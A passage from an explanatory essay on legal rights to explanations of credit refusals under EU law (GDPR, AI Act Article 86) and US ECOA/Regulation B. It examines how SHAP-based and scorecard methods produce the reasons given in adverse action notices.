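In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. Supporters see the proposal as a clarification that companies may automate a decision under the existing conditions even if a human could have made it. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early draft from the member states because it appeared to drop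 the change to Article 22.

That draft doesn't settle the matter, because the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had no position a few days later, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The German site KIberblick expects one in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

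Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates a second right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions that a company or public body takes "on the basis of the output" from a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender owes this explanation even if it bought the score from an agency, and even if an employee approves each refusal. The GDPR right, by contrast, is limited to decisions without real human involvement. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

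Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and the Council postponed other parts of the Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The rules that classify systems as high-risk now apply to uses such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. The regulation doesn't amend Article 86, but the right to an explanation depends on that classification, so a refused applicant probably can't rely on it before then.

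For private lenders, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, describes this as an exemption from the duties in one chapter of the Act. But the regulation's wording refers to the Act as a whole, which would include Article 86. The right to an explanation under that article could therefore depend on whether retraining a scoring model counts as a significant change in its design. A lender may consider retraining routine, even though it can change the main reason an applicant is given.

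## The reasons US lenders must give when they refuse credit

In the United States, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to an explanation even if they never complain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, a lender must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice either states the reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Unlike the European right to an explanation of automated decisions, this duty also covers decisions made by people.

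Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific and must indicate the principal ones. It isn't enough to tell someone that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant might not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. (The commentary's example is the age of a car.)

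The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. A sample credit-scoring letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists four: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries. The letter doesn't include their weights or the threshold.

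The applicant refused with a score of 31 would therefore learn much less than her SHAP values show. Her −15 for debt ratio and −4 for income would become two short phrases, such as "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which are both on the appendix's sample checklist.

Congress required these notices because lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit standing or correct a mistake. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces these aims to a 1976 Senate report and later court rulings. Even a brief reason can help an applicant find a mistake. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, she can get a free copy, and if the notice mentions her debts, she can check the report for a loan she has already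 repaid. She has less reason to check if the notice lists a different factor instead.

### What a short list does to small differences

A large difference between attributions can leave the notice unchanged, while a small one can alter it. If one method gives −15 for debt ratio and −4 for income and another gives −20 and −6, both produce the same notice. But suppose an applicant's five largest losses are 15, 6, 4, 2.1 and 2.0 points, and the lender reports four. Increasing the fifth loss by 0.2 points would replace the fourth reason in the notice, while reducing the largest from 15 to 10 would not change the notice.

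Which features are on the list therefore matters most. Longer lists changed more often when Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP, so a lender that gives more reasons isn't necessarily giving more reliable ones. Changes of sign also matter. A lender presumably lists only features that counted against the applicant, so a feature whose attribution moved from −3 to +1 would disappear from the notice.

Regulation B makes some of these inconsistencies a legal problem. SHAP's two lists for the same German Credit applicant shared no features, so they cannot both contain her principal reasons. Conditional SHAP has a clearer defect, because it can attribute part of a refusal to an overdraft that the model never used. The CFPB commentary limits the reasons for a refusal based on credit scoring to factors that the system scored.

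Several researchers recommend grouping correlated features because it makes explanations more stable, but it may also make a lender's reasons too vague. Under the CFPB appendix, a lender that treats bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately. By the same reasoning, "your income and debts" might not be specific enough if the model used only one of them. Combining salary and bonus into "income" seems easier to defend, since an applicant would understand much the same thing from either.

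A lender also has to explain the whole decision, which may involve more than the model. If it automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, it has to name the bankruptcy, regardless of the score's SHAP values. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from the employee's review. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relies on a credit bureau's score to disclose the "key factors" that lowered it, but disclosing them doesn't satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA.

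### From points to reasons in a scorecard

The traditional credit model is a scorecard, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender mostly has to rank the features by the points the applicant lost on each, which requires a baseline to measure the loss against. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable baselines, the average points of all applicants and the average points of applicants who only just passed.

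The notice can differ depending on whether the lender compares an applicant with the average applicant or with those who only just passed. Suppose the lender with the linear model refuses someone who earns 32,000 and spends 37 percent of it on debt. Her score is 60 + 16 − 37 = 39, one point below the threshold. The average applicant earns 40,000 and spends 30 percent on debt. Those who only just passed earn 36,000 and spend 38 percent on average, for a score of 40.

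| Compared with | Income | Debt ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −4 | −7 | −11 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The lender may use either comparison. Under the first, the main reason for refusing her credit is her debt ratio. Under the second, her debt ratio counts slightly in her favour and the only reason is her income.

Both rows are also SHAP values, computed with different background data. For an additive model, using all applicants as the background gives exactly the point losses of one accepted method, and using the barely approved applicants gives those of the other. So US regulators have long accepted that a refusal can have more than one correct list of reasons, depending on the comparison group.

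The comparison with people who only just passed has an advantage for an applicant who wants to reapply, because its numbers add up to the gap between her score and theirs, which is close to the number of points she needs. Either cutting her debt ratio by one percentage point or earning 2,000 more would get her the loan, so her income is not the only thing that can help.

The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. This helps little with a complex model, because both comparisons need a separate score for each factor, and a model with interactions has no such scores.

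### Choosing an approved applicant for comparison

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for models whose features interact. The method compares the refused applicant with a single approved reference case and divides the difference between the model's predictions for the two among the features.

Suppose a model predicts risk from job tenure alone when the debt ratio is above 40 percent, and from credit inquiries alone otherwise. An applicant with short tenure, many inquiries and a debt ratio of 41 percent has a predicted risk of 0.6. The reference case also has short tenure, but has few inquiries, a debt ratio below 40 percent and a predicted risk of 0.1, so the difference to explain is 0.5.

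1. Give the reference case her many inquiries and nothing else. The risk rises to 0.6, an effect of 0.5.
2. Give the reference case her high debt ratio instead. The model now looks at tenure, which is short, so the risk again rises to 0.6, an effect of 0.5.
3. Give the reference case both. The risk is still 0.6.
4. The separate effects add up to 1.0, but the gap is only 0.5, so the interaction is −0.5.
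5. Split the interaction equally. Inquiries and debt ratio each get 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and tenure gets 0 because the two people don't differ in it.

With more features, the same approach leads to the Shapley value, with one approved case as the background data. It needs no random sample of past applicants, which removes one source of disagreement between repeated runs. Choosing the reference case then becomes the important decision, as these three approved people show:

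| Approved reference case | Tenure | Inquiries | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tenure, few inquiries, low debt ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Long tenure, few inquiries, low debt ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Long tenure, many inquiries, high debt ratio | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A lender could therefore tell her that it refused her for her inquiries and debts, for her tenure and inquiries, or for her tenure alone. Notices based on the first and last rows would both be true to the model, because she would have got the loan with fewer inquiries and a lower debt ratio together, or with longer tenure alone. The middle row is less useful because it includes inquiries, even though longer tenure would have been enough.

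One sensible rule is to compare the applicant with the approved person who differs from her in the fewest features. Here that is the person in the last row, and the resulting reason is the only single change that would have reversed the decision. In real data, several approved people may be about equally close to her, so the lender would also need a rule for choosing among them, fixed in advance so that it can't pick a convenient reference case for each applicant.

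Under Regulation B, "length of employment" would probably be enough for her notice, since the lender doesn't have to explain how or why her tenure counted. That phrase seems less likely to meet the European court's standard, because it leaves out the rule that made tenure decisive. It is less clear whether the US notice should also list her debt ratio, since the ratio only determined which of her other features counted.

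### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre in Washington, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test whether explanation tools are good enough for these notices. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), covers tools from seven technology companies as well as open-source methods. The researchers applied them to models of credit card default, from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks.

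To test fidelity, they changed the features that a tool had identified as reasons and compared the fall in predicted risk with the fall from changing randomly chosen features. Some tools identified features that mattered to the prediction, even in complex models. But the tools varied in quality, they didn't always identify the same features for the same applicant, and none was best on every test.

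This is encouraging evidence that a notice based on a complex model can be informative. Beating random features is fairly easy, though, because many features in a large credit model hardly affect any one person's score. A tool could do much better than chance and still omit one of the four most important reasons.

When features interact, the result of such a test can also depend on whether it changes the named features one at a time or together. Suppose a notice names the 41 percent applicant's inquiries and debt ratio. Changing either one alone leaves her risk at 0.6, but changing both lowers it to 0.1, so the notice would pass only if the test changed them together.

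In a circular the same year, the CFPB told lenders that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from giving accurate reasons, and that they may not use a model that prevents them from doing so. A footnote described post hoc explanations, such as those produced by SHAP and LIME, as approximations of a model. It said lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

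Validation involves at least two checks. A lender can compare a quick SHAP estimate with the exact SHAP values to see whether the software calculated correctly. It can also change the reported features and rerun the model to see whether they affected the decision. A list can pass the first check and fail the second, as when SHAP ranked a clean repayment record first for a woman whose refusal didn't depend on it.

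### Models that need no approximation

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that lenders and others should avoid the problem by using interpretable models. She points out that a separate explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because it would then be the model itself and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for 90 percent of cases is wrong for the other 10 percent, and the person reading it can't tell which group their case is in.

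Her argument applies best to LIME and other methods that imitate a model with a simpler one. Exact SHAP values don't do this, and the main source of error is what readers infer from them. The remedy also works for SHAP, because in an additive model a given feature value contributes the same amount whatever the other features are.

Similar applicants therefore get different reasons in their notices only because of differences the lender can identify. Retraining could still change the points, and the lender would still have to choose a comparison group, but the lender would not need to divide interactions among features.

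A less restrictive option is a monotonic constraint, which forces the model's output to move in only one direction as a feature increases. For example, a lender might require that a higher debt ratio never lowers the predicted risk. The model with tenure, inquiries and debt ratio breaks this rule. An applicant with long tenure and many inquiries has a predicted risk of 0.6 at a debt ratio of 39 percent but 0.1 at 41 percent, so he could get a loan by taking on more debt.

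Suppose the lender constrains the model so that a worse value on any feature never lowers the predicted risk, and compares a refused applicant with an approved person who is at least as good on every feature. Replacing any of the approved person's values with the applicant's then either raises the predicted risk or leaves it unchanged. Each Shapley value is an average of such changes, so it either counts against the applicant or is zero. The constraint doesn't remove interactions, so the lender would still have to decide how to divide their effects among the features.

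### The cost in accuracy

Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate than complex ones when the data consists of meaningful, well-prepared features. Credit data provides some support for this view. In 2018, the scoring company FICO held a competition to explain predictions about home-equity credit. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), including Rudin, entered a model that calculates a risk from each of several groups of related features and then combines these risks. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, they report that it was about as accurate as neural networks and boosted trees.

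However, credit specialists had already turned that dataset's raw records into informative features, which reduces what a complex model can add. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictably Unequal?* that a random forest predicted default on US mortgages somewhat better than logistic regression. They also estimated that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to gain from a switch to the random forest.

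An additive model can do better than logistic regression because it can use a curve or a set of steps for each feature. As Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison suggested, the loss of accuracy from using an additive model instead of a complex one seems to be small in many cases but not always zero. A lender can measure this loss by training both kinds of model on its own applicants. Even a small loss may be expensive for a lender with millions of loans, so it will want to know the amount before giving up a complex model.

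### Objections to scorecards

Some people argue that large scorecards aren't really interpretable, because nobody can keep 200 features in mind and an employee who inspects the full table may miss an unreasonable rule. This is a bigger problem for auditing the model than for writing an individual notice, since the lender can calculate every contribution exactly and report the four largest losses without the applicant having to read the whole scorecard. Auditors can at least examine one feature at a time, because its effect doesn't depend on the other 199.

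Correlated features are a more serious problem. The two equally accurate models that yielded different reasons for the same refusal, income in one and debt in the other, were both additive, and reading them doesn't show which reason is better. But an additive model makes the arbitrary choice visible, so a lender could decide to divide the points between the two features instead of leaving the split to chance.

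Additive models also leave out real interactions between features. If risk depends on tenure when the debt ratio is above 40 percent and on inquiries when it is below, a lender that used an additive model to get simpler reasons would treat applicants with different risks alike, and could refuse loans to some reliable borrowers.

As a compromise, the lender could use one scorecard for people with debt ratios above 40 percent and another for everyone else. Each would be additive, together they would reproduce the original model exactly, and the 41 percent applicant's reason would be her tenure. People at the lender could also see the switch at 40 percent and ask whether it made sense. This approach works when only a few interactions are important. With dozens, the lender would need so many scorecards that it would lose most of the benefit.

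### US law in December 2026

The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawals are not necessarily final, because the CFPB is still reviewing its guidance.

The duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circular. The statute accepts a statement of reasons "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken", and Regulation B and its official commentary still require the reasons to describe the factors actually scored. A lender that gives inaccurate SHAP-based reasons can therefore still break the law. But lenders no longer have the circular's explicit instruction to validate the explanation method, or its clear warning that some models might be too opaque to use.

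On the same day, the CFPB also withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which told lenders that use complex models not to rely on the sample checklist if its reasons don't match the real ones. This withdrawal makes less difference, because the CFPB appendix already contains the rule. A lender that uses a factor not listed on the form has to add it or write it under "other" rather than tick the closest item.

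In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the rules on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programs, but did not change the section on notices. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The amendments do affect what an applicant could achieve with the reasons she receives. The regulation previously recognised disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The CFPB now holds that ECOA doesn't prohibit this. The lender that takes 10 points from everyone in a district where most minority applicants live must still disclose the deduction if it is a principal reason for a refusal. But under the new text, the deduction is discriminatory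 only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, so the courts may still disagree with the agency.

Using a protected characteristic directly remains unlawful. The only one the commentary allows as a variable is age, which a statistically sound scoring system may include under certain conditions. A US lender therefore couldn't use the model that scores women by tenure and men by inquiries, even if it approved women and men at the same rate.

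Under a further rule from May 2026, lenders no longer have to include their reasons for refusing small-business loans in the data they report about those loans (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Lenders must still notify applicants, but outsiders lose a source they could have used to compare the reasons given to different groups.

States can require more than the federal rules do. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version first passed in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, required a company to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how an AI system had contributed to it. It also let people correct inaccurate personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If a lender refused someone because it counted a loan she had already repaid, being able to correct the data and appeal would help her more than a longer list of reasons.
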